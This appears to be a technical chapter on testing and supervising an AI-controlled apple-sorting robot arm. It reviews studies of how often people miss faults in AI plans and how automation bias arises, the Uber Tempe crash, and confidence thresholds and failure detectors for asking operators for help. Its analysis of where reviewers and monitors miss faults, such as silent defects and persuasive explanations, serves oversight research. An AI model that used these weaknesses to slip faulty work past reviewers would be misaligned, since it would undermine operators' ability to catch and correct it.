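| Automatic checks | Compare the text with the last approved version and with the written limits | No unexplained change; every position and tool exists; speed at most 0.5 m/s; grip force below 10 newtons |
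| Simulation | Run five full trays without restarting, with apples of 60, 75 and 90 mm, some of them 5 mm off centre or touching | Every apple in the correct tray; no collisions; all joints at least 10 degrees from their limits; the arm stops if the camera signal fails |
| Slow run | Run the real arm at 0.1 m/s, first empty and then with 30 apples, half of them wet | No unexpected movement, no drops, and no need for the operator to press stop |
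| Full speed | Run 50 apples at 0.25 m/s, then 300 at 0.5 m/s, with the operator watching | No collisions or drops; at most three apples in the wrong tray; no new bruises after two days |

Software can determine whether the program passes the first two stages, but the designer should choose some of the simulated cases and watch the closest approaches before releasing the program to the arm. The operator runs the last two stages, and the packers inspect the fruit.

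During the slow run, everyone stays outside the arm's reach, and the operator keeps a hand on the stop button. If the operator takes one second to notice a problem and press the button, the arm travels 10 cm at 0.1 m/s but 50 cm at full speed, plus its braking distance. The button therefore gives much less protection in the last stage, so collisions have to be found in earlier stages.

A slow run also hides some faults. Stopping a 300 g apple within 0.1 seconds takes 1.5 newtons at full speed but only 0.3 newtons at 0.1 m/s, so a grip that seems secure in the slow run may still slip at a higher speed. The 50 apples at 0.25 m/s should reveal a weak grip before the arm reaches full speed.

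A run without drops is stronger evidence when it includes more apples. If the true drop rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no drops in $n$ apples is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 apples, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. A run of 300 without a drop therefore gives good reason to believe that the arm drops fewer than one apple in 100, but not that it drops fewer than one in 1,000. By the same standard, 30 apples without a drop in the slow run rule out only drop rates above about 10%.

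If the program fails at any stage, the corrected version returns to the automatic checks. The designer should also add the failed case to the simulation, so that every later program has to pass it.

The first and third stages are different for a learned policy. In the first, the designer reviews the reward function instead of comparing text. In the third, slowing the arm may change the policy's behaviour, because the policy reacts to the speeds it senses and may never have trained at 0.1 m/s. The team could train the policy at several speeds, or do the first physical run with soft dummy apples and nothing hard within reach, while a separate controller limits the arm's speed and force.

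Bruises take two days to appear, so the shed shouldn't sell the test apples or start normal production before then. The packers can mark every apple that is already bruised before the run, then cut open the others two days after it. If they find new bruises even though the recorded grip force stayed below 10 newtons, the limit may be too high, and the team has to measure again how hard the arm can squeeze without bruising the apples.

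## How often people catch errors in generated plans

The packing shed's release procedure depends on the designer spotting bad movements in the simulator and the operator spotting them on the arm. Researchers measure this ability by giving people AI output with known faults and counting how many they flag. In the experiments closest to robotics, people caught from about one in eight faults to nearly two in three, depending on the task and what they could see.

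### Plans for a robot with two grippers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 online participants to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms with two grippers. Each plan was a list of steps in plain English. Participants judged two plans in each of four sessions and earned a bonus for accepting sound plans and rejecting faulty ones.

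| What participants judged | Faulty plans | Correct judgements out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan from a conventional search program | 0 of 2 | 1.76 |
| A plan from GPT-4o | 1 of 2 | 1.52 |
| A plan from GPT-4o, with an explanation | 1 of 2 | 1.76 |
| A plan from GPT-4o, after one revision | 1 of 2 before revision | 1.38 |

Someone guessing would get one out of two on average. The average scores combine missed faults with false alarms, but the two can be roughly separated. With one faulty and one sound plan, a score of 1.52 means that the catch rate was 52 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate. Participants wrongly rejected 12% of the search program's plans. If they rejected GPT-4o's sound plans equally often, they caught about 64% of its faulty ones. That is a fairly good result, but the task made it easier to achieve, because anyone patient enough can trace each ball from room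 to room and see whether it arrives.

The explanations appear to have helped, with a statistically significant improvement over the plain plans. But each explanation also told participants whether the plan was right before they made their own judgement. One, for example, pointed out that the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. Participants still got 12% of the judgements wrong. Because the researchers had prepared the explanations by hand, the score of 1.76 measures how often people accept a correct verdict. It is weak evidence of whether a language model's own explanation would help them find a fault.

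For the revised plans, participants chose one of two steps, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. The new plan could still be faulty. Participants judged these plans slightly less accurately than the plain ones and reported slightly more trust in the planner (4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale), but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan and so read it less critically. The revised plans may also have been harder to judge, but the suggestion fits Solomon and colleagues' lava game, where people tended to assume that their feedback had improved a policy. At the shed, someone other than the person who asked for a revision should check the result.

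### Editing a plan or approving its steps

People can edit a plan before it runs or approve each action while it runs. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both approaches with 248 online participants. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. Three of the six plans were faulty. One group only watched, one could edit the plans, one could approve or correct each action, and one could do both.

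All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. Among the 127 who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 13% distrusted the faulty plans and 13% distrusted the sound ones, so their distrust didn't indicate which plans were faulty.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because experts had rated the plans as written and a faulty plan sometimes worked anyway. The credit card plan counted as faulty but led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The currency exchange is a clearer case. The customer wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. The tutorial had explained that the software could carry out only one action per step. Every run of the unedited plan left out a transaction, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted it.

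After the assistant carried out the plan, 48% and 44% of the same two groups distrusted the outcome. So at least twice as many people caught the fault from the outcome as from reading the plan. This is a good reason for the shed's designer to watch a simulated run even when the program is short enough to read.

Taking part had mixed effects on the results:

- **Editing** raised the success rate of the currency exchange from zero to between 10% and 13%. But it damaged a sound plan for setting an alarm, which worked 89% to 95% of the time without editing and 75% to 82% with it.
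- **Approving actions** helped with a holiday booking, where the plan was sound but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23%, so more than three quarters of the people who checked every action still ended up with the wrong trip.
- **Approving actions without editing** could not rescue the currency exchange at all, because the fault was already in the plan.

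Across all six jobs, 54% of runs succeeded when people only watched and 56% when they could both edit and approve, a difference that isn't significant. Taking part also increased people's workload. He et al. conclude that the amount of involvement should depend on the task and the user. For the shed, the damage to the alarm plan suggests that the designer should name the fault to be fixed before changing a program by hand.

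### Experts and planted faults

Online workers have little at stake, but experts can miss errors too. Two studies planted faults in AI output and gave it to experts, though neither involved robots. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they noticed that the AI's rating was wrong.

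*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the other study, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each one. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

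| Study | Reviewers | Share faulty | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, plain plans | Online participants | 1 in 2 | About 64% | About 12% (assumed) |
| He and colleagues, unedited plans | Online participants | 3 in 6 | 13% | 13% |
| *EduPanel* | Teaching experts | Not comparable | 44% | 10% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | At least 20% | 20% |
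| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 12 in 40 | At least 46% | 18% |

The radiologists' catch rates are minimums, because a radiologist might have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. The rows come from very different tasks, so they don't show which group catches errors best. Even very experienced radiologists, doing a task from their own job, gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion.

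### Automation bias

The planning experiments can't show that automation bias causes such misses, because they don't compare people who see the machine's answer with people who don't. The participants who missed the fault in the currency plan might have missed it in a colleague's plan too. Medicine provides better evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites research in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found without help.

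People may defer to advice from other people as well as from machines. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. A second person who reads the first reviewer's verdict before looking at a program could therefore defer to that verdict even when it is wrong.

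The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. If the shed's software accepts a program with one click but requires a written report to reject it, the extra work alone will let some faults through.

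The size of the bias varies widely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. Five of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, possibly because a reader who finds a mammogram hard to classify has little basis for rejecting a wrong suggestion.

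Training may also help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates don't include cases where the AI left something out and the person failed to notice, and a missing step can be just as dangerous in a robot program.

### Rare faults

Between 30% and 50% of the items in the planning and mammogram studies were faulty, so rarity can't explain why people missed faults. At the shed, perhaps one program in 200 is still faulty after simulation, and reviewers could well catch a smaller share of the faults when nearly every program is fine. None of these experiments varied the share of faulty items, so the size of any drop is unknown.

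Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the share of errors but measured people's reliance on the tool rather than how often they caught its errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

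People therefore relied on the tool more when they had seen fewer errors, which is sensible, but they adjusted very little. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents on average after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. The bids differed by six cents instead of 20. Caution about gambling may explain part of the gap, and so may having to write their own prompts.

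Failures on easy diagrams didn't put people off significantly more than failures on hard ones, though Anthis and colleagues had expected them to. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents. So a designer may not become much more suspicious after seeing a generator fail at a simple step, such as closing the gripper before lifting, than after seeing it fail at a difficult movement. The designer should still check the simple steps, because a program that handles a crowded tray may get them wrong.

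Also, when faulty programs are rare, a larger share of flags are false alarms, and reviewers get less practice at spotting faults. A reviewer with the 44% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate from *EduPanel* would flag about two of the five faulty programs in a batch of 1,000, along with about 100 sound ones. At those rates, a designer who reviews 20 programs a week would see a faulty one about every ten weeks and catch one about every 23 weeks.

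### Faults that look fine

Plausible appearance explains more of the data than rarity does. If people judge output mainly by how it looks, they should catch large errors more often than small ones. In the teaching videos, experts did so, catching 29% of the planted errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and 55% of those four points off. The currency plan also fits this explanation, since it read well and mentioned both transactions, and many people noticed the fault only after one of them was missing.

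Code allows a more direct test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a coding agent to write small Python functions. Some functions had a "blatant" defect, which made the supplied tests fail and was pointed out in a comment. Others had a "silent" defect and passed every supplied test. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and question the agent.

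Silent defects are faults that remain after automatic checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing silent defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. At the shed, running the sorting program again on ordinary apples would be a generic check, while running it on two touching apples would be a diagnostic one, because the camera might count them as one apple.

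Appearance can mislead in the other direction too, as it did for the people who rejected good drones because they looked odd.

### Why an explanation can make things worse

An explanation helps a reviewer only if sound and faulty programs come with different explanations. Suppose a convincing explanation accompanies a share $s$ of sound programs and a share $f$ of faulty ones. Seeing one should then multiply the odds that the program is sound by

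$$\frac{s}{f}.$$

A fluent language model can defend almost anything it writes, so the two shares may be close. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.90$, the model's defense of a program raises the chance that the program is sound from 90% to only 90.5%. A reviewer whose confidence rises much more than that will accept more programs, both sound and faulty. In the ball-carrying experiment, by contrast, the researchers' explanations always named the fault, so $f$ was effectively zero.

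Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) similarly note, citing earlier research, that explanations can fail to reduce overreliance and may increase it, because people take an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. This would also help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across many experiments.

The most useful explanations are therefore easier for a person to check than the program itself. For example, "The gripper closes to 64 mm and stops at 6 newtons" makes two claims that the designer can compare with the simulator's record, whereas "The arm moves gently to protect the fruit" would fit any program. The designer should also write down a judgement before reading any explanation. No experiment here tested that order, but it would preserve whatever the designer noticed unaided, which some of the X-ray readers lost when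 the prompts were wrong.

### Prompts that force a reviewer to think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue, such as a question they have to answer before the "accept" button works. Ghosh and colleagues tested two such functions on 214 online participants. Each participant reviewed five plans for writing tasks and the drafts GPT-4o had produced from them. Three plans were faulty: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

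One prompt was to pick a step and identify an assumption the AI had made there. The other was to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. Some participants got both prompts, and some got neither. In separate interviews, one person skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin. The question about assumptions then led them to notice that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in its source.

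Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt worked best. In their main analysis, people who received it judged the plans more accurately and accepted fewer faulty ones than people who received the "what if" prompt. But neither prompt was significantly better than no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly improve their judgements.

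A second analysis in the paper's appendix gives the opposite order. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both, 52% with neither and 58% with "what if". This analysis probably counted wrong judgements as right ones. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which matches the order in the main text. The two analyses conflict in the same way on faulty and sound plans. The paper doesn't mention the conflict, so its headline result is weak evidence until someone resolves it.

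Asking the question takes little effort, so it is worth trying in the shed anyway. Before accepting a program, the designer could write down one assumption it depends on, such as "every tray is empty at the start", and then simulate a case where that assumption is false. The simulation can reveal a fault even if the designer's reasoning is poor.

### What engineers rely on instead of vigilance

In *Controlling Context*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how engineers in fields that require precision stay alert to errors as generative tools seem to become more accurate. They interviewed ten hardware and seven software engineers at a large chip company, all heavy users of its internal AI tools. None saw inaccuracy as a reason to avoid the tools.

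The engineers relied more on the checks in their workflow than on watching closely. Colleagues review code, unit tests run each small piece separately, and validation and verification take up more than half of the total effort in chip design. The engineers also kept each request small. One found that the tool did well with 10 to 20 lines of code but could go "off the rails" with 100. Most thought generating a whole application at once was a bad idea because it would defeat the checks.

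Staff at the shed can copy this by asking for the program in pieces (finding the apple, gripping it, placing it) and testing each before joining them, but they don't have a department of colleagues to review their work. The interviews can't show whether the engineers' confidence was justified, because Moss and colleagues counted no errors, selected people who already used the tools heavily, and spoke to them about six months after the tools appeared.

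No study appears to have given professional engineers or robot operators generated plans with a known number of faults and counted how many they caught. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) describes a related case, in which a physicist corrected an AI's mistakes in the design of a particle detector, including an estimate that was off by a factor of two. But nobody knows how many mistakes the physicist missed, so the catch rate can't be calculated.

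The percentages from online workers, writing tasks and X-rays don't transfer directly to a robot cell. A designer who will have to repair the arm has more reason to be careful than someone earning five pence for each good plan, and can also run a simulation. On the other hand, real faults are rarer than planted ones. The plans in these experiments also came from older models, and silent faults probably make up a larger share of current models' errors. Some patterns should carry over better, especially that people catch more faults when they see what a plan does and when the fault is large.

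The shed can use even rough catch rates to decide how to spend the designer's time. In the earlier example of a $5,000 crash and a $5 review, the review saves money only if the designer catches more than 20% of errors. Reading the program would not save money if the designer did no better than the 11% to 20% of people who distrusted the currency plan on paper. If the designer matched the 44% that one group reached after seeing the outcome, a review would save an average of $11 in crash costs. The designer could then spend 20 minutes watching simulated runs, twice as long as the original review, and the shed would still save slightly more than it spent.

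## Supervising a robot while it acts

Once the packing shed's arm is sorting about 15 apples a minute, the operator takes over from the designer in catching faults. Suppose the team also adds a vision-language-action model to free jammed apples, because nobody could write a program for every way an apple can get stuck. The operator could approve each action, watch the arm and step in when something looks wrong, or do other work until the robot signals for help.

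| Arrangement | Attention | Time to react | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Every proposal | As long as needed, because the arm waits | Approval becomes a habit |
| Watching and intervening | Continuous | Often a few seconds or less | The operator misses a rare fault |
| Robot asks when unsure | Only when a request arrives | As long as the arm can wait safely | The robot acts wrongly without asking |

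Even if the operator approved only whole movements, such as "pick up this apple", the arm would need 900 approvals an hour. At two seconds each, these would take half the operator's time, and the arm would stand still while it waited. In the holiday-booking task that He and colleagues studied, most people who checked every action still ended up with the wrong trip, and 900 nearly identical movements would probably be harder to check carefully. It is better to require approval only for rare, slow steps, such as restarting the arm after a jam.

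Watching lets the arm run at full speed, but only works if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}},$$

where $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the damage, and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the machine takes to stop. An operator who is looking at the arm might need one second in total. For an operator who is looking elsewhere, $t_{\text{notice}}$ has no upper limit.

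If the robot alerts the operator when it needs help, the operator doesn't have to watch it and can supervise several robots. The hard part is then getting the software to detect when the robot needs a person.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

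| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
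| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. By the time it predicted a collision, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to act during that second. The car didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and it travelled about 19 metres before the delay ended.

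The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

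The investigators describe her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. We can't tell from one crash whether a lack of emergencies led her to watch television, and another operator might have obeyed the rules. But the NTSB cites earlier research in which people were worse at detecting failures when the automation failed less often. So an operator who performs well in the first week with a new robot may do worse after a month without a fault.

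Uber had also removed or neglected other protections. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators, which could have revealed the phone use. Volvo's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

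For the shed, this is a strong reason to leave the arm's collision stop on when the new model takes control, even if the two systems sometimes interfere with each other. The model should also alert the operator as soon as its predictions become uncertain. Earlier alerts bring more false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid, so the team needs a principled way to choose the threshold.

### Setting the threshold from past cases

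*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) chose the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide which options a system should keep. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and reads the model's confidence in each.

Those confidence figures can be badly wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take them at face value. At the shed, the method would work like this:

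1. The team collects 400 past jams, and a person labels the right action for each.
2. For each jam, software calculates a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right action. A high score means that the model gave the right action little chance.
3. Software sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With $N$ cases and a tolerated error of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the score in position
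$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil = \lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341.$$
4. In a new jam, an action passes if 1 minus the model's confidence in it is no higher than the 341st smallest score.
5. If exactly one action passes, the robot carries it out. If more than one passes, the robot asks.

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.78, so that an action passes with a confidence of at least 0.22. An apple is now stuck between the gripper and the edge of a tray, and the model gives these confidences:

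| Action | Confidence | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the fingers and back away | 0.46 | Yes |
| Lift the apple straight up | 0.31 | Yes |
| Push the apple down into the tray | 0.12 | No |
| Stop so that a person can clear it by hand | 0.07 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |

Two actions pass, so the robot asks. If the model had given 0.81 to opening the fingers, no other action could have passed, and the robot would have acted without asking.

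The 341st score works because a new jam from the same source as the 400 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the first 341 places is 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's confidences are poor, though a poor model will lead to more requests for help. Ren and colleagues compared two language models at the same 85% target. The better one needed help in 67% of cases and the other in 86%.

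### What the guarantee covers

The calibration guarantees that the right action will be among those that pass in at least 85% of new cases, on average over all the sets of 400 cases that the team might have collected. For about one set in a hundred, the true figure would be roughly 81% or lower. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by calibrating at a stricter level. To be 99% sure of reaching 85%, the shed would use about the 357th smallest score, which lets more actions pass and makes the robot ask more often.

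Even when the right action is on the list, a task can fail because the operator chooses wrongly, the software has misidentified the objects, or the arm can't carry out the choice. In Ren and colleagues' tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded. Without any help, 51% succeeded. In another test, a robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

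The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the robot is right when it acts alone. In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33 of every 100 cases. If all 15 tolerated errors fell among those 33, the robot would be wrong in 45% of them, and the guarantee would still hold. The team should therefore measure the error rate for unassisted actions separately.

Changing conditions weaken the guarantee further, because the ranking argument needs new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. Statisticians call the exact requirement exchangeability, and *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) lists it as a condition of its own coverage guarantee. Suppose 90% of the shed's calibration jams involved dry apples and 10% wet ones, and the right action passed in 90% of the dry cases but only 40% of the wet ones:

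$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85.$$

In a rainy week when half the jams involve wet apples, coverage falls to $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.65$, even though the model and the threshold have not changed.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that the standard method fell short of its intended coverage in some tests on synthetic data when the mix of cases changed. On a language task, it still came close to the target on average, though its results varied more than those of a method built to handle such shifts. The shed could calibrate wet and dry apples separately if the software can tell them apart and the team has enough wet cases.

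### From plans to movements

KnowNo checks the robot's choice of step but assumes the robot can carry it out. Later systems have tried to ask fewer questions or to apply a similar method to the robot's movements.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the rule that the robot asks a person when more than one action passes the confidence threshold, but trains the language model further so that this happens less often. It reports that a substantially smaller share of steps need a person than with ordinary training or with an earlier method designed for conformal prediction.

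*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, a system that gives a vision-language-action model examples from a memory of expert demonstrations. A small added network estimates how far the model's proposed movement is from what the expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system requests the movement from the expert.

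A single movement can be slightly wrong without spoiling a task, so Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures. They accepted a threshold only if the count was too low to be plausibly due to luck. For example, to certify a failure rate of at most 20% from 200 runs, with a 5% risk of being wrong, a team can accept no more than 30 failures. If the team tries ten thresholds on those runs, one might pass by luck, so the limit drops to 25.

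They tested the system in simulation with three vision-language-action models:

| Model | Success without help | Success with help | Decisions passed to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

Some of the improvement comes simply from handing work to an expert. With equally frequent handovers at random moments, π0-FAST succeeded in 65.5% of tasks. Choosing the moments well therefore accounted for 6.5 of the 9.2 percentage points gained.

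R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group, but some targets were low. On long tasks, π0-FAST had a target of 40% and reached 42.7% while passing two thirds of its decisions to the expert. The expert was a trained policy that could answer every request immediately. A person who had to supply half of a robot's movements would effectively be driving it. These results support the method for choosing when to request help, but they don't show that a human operator could answer requests quickly enough.

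### Detecting a failure in progress

A robot can also be confident and wrong, so it needs a failure detector as a second safeguard. This software looks for signs that the task is going badly, producing a score throughout the task and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Detectors are especially useful for robot foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include vision-language-action models, because these are often given tasks they haven't been tested on. According to *SAFE* (2025), their success rates reach 80% to 90% on familiar tasks but fall to between 30% and 60% on new ones.

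SAFE is a small network that reads the internal numbers a robot model computes while choosing a movement. Its developers noticed that these numbers formed similar patterns during failures on quite different tasks. They trained the network on successful and failed runs, then tested it on both familiar and unseen tasks. Running it takes less than a thousandth of a second per step.

In simulation, one version of SAFE achieved 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. These figures are the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run, so random guessing would achieve 50%. The detector is useful, but if the shed relied on it alone, it would miss many failures or raise many false alarms. The developers also tested it on a physical arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, where it again did at least about as well as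 the other detectors they tried.

SAFE also sets its threshold by conformal prediction, but uses only successful runs for calibration. This limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the calibration set, so it isn't guaranteed for a new task.

As in program review, false alarms can outnumber real ones when failures are rare. If the arm fails on 40 of 1,000 apples, a detector that catches 70% of the failures but also flags 5% of the successes would produce 28 real alarms and 48 false ones.

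A fixed threshold adds to the problem because scores naturally rise and fall as the arm reaches, grips and places. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore uses a separate threshold for each moment, based on the scores of successful runs at that moment. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two scores and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold. This can catch failures that one score would miss, but if each score has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate could reach 10%. Its developers tested it on six physical tasks but evaluated the competing methods on recordings, because those methods were too slow to run live.

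An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful, but papers calculate average detection time differently. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) averages only over the failures that the detector caught, while SAFE's evaluation counts a missed failure as an alarm at the very end of the task. Suppose a detector catches two of ten failures, each a fifth of the way through the task, and misses the other eight. Its average detection time is 20% of the task by the first method and 84% by the second. An operator can't work out from either figure how many seconds are left to act, so the shed should record the time between each alarm and the damage. *FailureSpot* (2026) would help with this because it focuses on when a failure begins, and an alarm that comes three seconds after the apple slips is late even if it comes early in the task.

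Software is less good at identifying what went wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that a detector correctly identified the kind of failure on a physical robot 54% to 57% of the time on familiar tasks, depending on the version, but only 13% to 22% of the time on new ones. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. An operator dealing with an unfamiliar jam should therefore see an image of it before any diagnosis.

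### Turning corrections into training data

An operator who takes over a robot also produces an example of what it should have done. Training on these examples focuses the operator's effort on situations where the policy fails, whereas a full demonstration also covers parts of the task the policy already does well.

*AutoIntervene* (2026) measured this advantage on seven tasks. The average success rate rose by 49.1 percentage points after two rounds of corrections. The method also did better than recording more full demonstrations and took about 74% less additional recording time. That figure covers only recorded control time, and an operator may spend much longer waiting for a failure. The software returns control to the policy once both the situation and the policy's next action resemble earlier demonstrations. When operators choose that moment themselves, they may return control late and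 record movements the policy didn't need to learn.

*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed data from real users and found that people step in when the robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are often not the best available. It therefore treats a correction as a reason to explore similar actions, not as a movement to copy exactly. Training gives extra reward for trying those actions, but only in situations where a person intervened.

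Another approach is to copy only what people do consistently. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct a proposed movement and how much those corrections vary in each direction. If the shed's operators always slowed the arm before the tray but approached it from different sides, the policy would have to slow down but could approach from any side. On three physical tasks, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other training methods. It also needed the fewest interventions on every task. Three tasks are too few to show how well BEE would work with fruit.

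Q-OIL's finding about stalled progress also matters for bruising in the shed. An operator will probably free a stuck apple, but may not correct a grip that is slightly too hard, because the arm keeps moving and the bruise appears two days later. If training treats every movement the operator didn't interrupt as a good one, the policy will learn to avoid jams but will keep bruising fruit. The training data therefore needs to include the packers' inspection results as well as the operator's corrections.

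A policy trained on corrections is a new policy, so the team has to put it through the release stages again. It also has to recalibrate the threshold for asking for help. Liu and colleagues added the expert's corrections to R2-VLA's memory in rounds and found that the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less. But each addition changed how the robot behaved, so the old threshold's guarantee no longer held, and they recalculated the threshold after every round using fresh cases.

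### Asking for help with a jammed apple

A request for help should include the scene, what the robot has already tried, the options, the time left, and what will happen if nobody answers. This list is a working rule based on the cases above, not the result of an experiment.

In the earlier jam example, suppose the arm has stopped but the conveyor is still bringing 15 apples a minute. There is room for 12 more, so apples will start to pile up after 48 seconds.

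| Part of the request | What the operator gets |
|---|---|
| Scene | A live picture of the gripper and tray, and a clip of the five seconds before the arm stopped |
| What the robot tried | Opened the fingers by 5 mm, then backed up 10 mm; the apple didn't move either time |
| Options | Open the fingers fully and back away (the apple may drop 40 mm); lift straight up (the apple may scrape the tray); none of these, keep the arm stopped |
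| Time left | 40 seconds until the conveyor stops |
| If nobody answers | The conveyor stops, the arm stays still, and the fingers hold the apple at 5 newtons |

The operator hasn't been watching, so the clip and the list of attempts have to supply what someone watching would already know. They also keep the operator from choosing something that has just failed. The confidences of 0.46 and 0.31 are deliberately left out because they could sway the operator, just as a machine's verdict sways someone reviewing a plan. No option should be selected in advance, for the same reason.

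The options shown to the operator have to include "None of these", even though it didn't pass the threshold. In up to 15% of cases the right action won't be among those that pass, and an operator who sees only two buttons, both for wrong actions, may press the less bad one.

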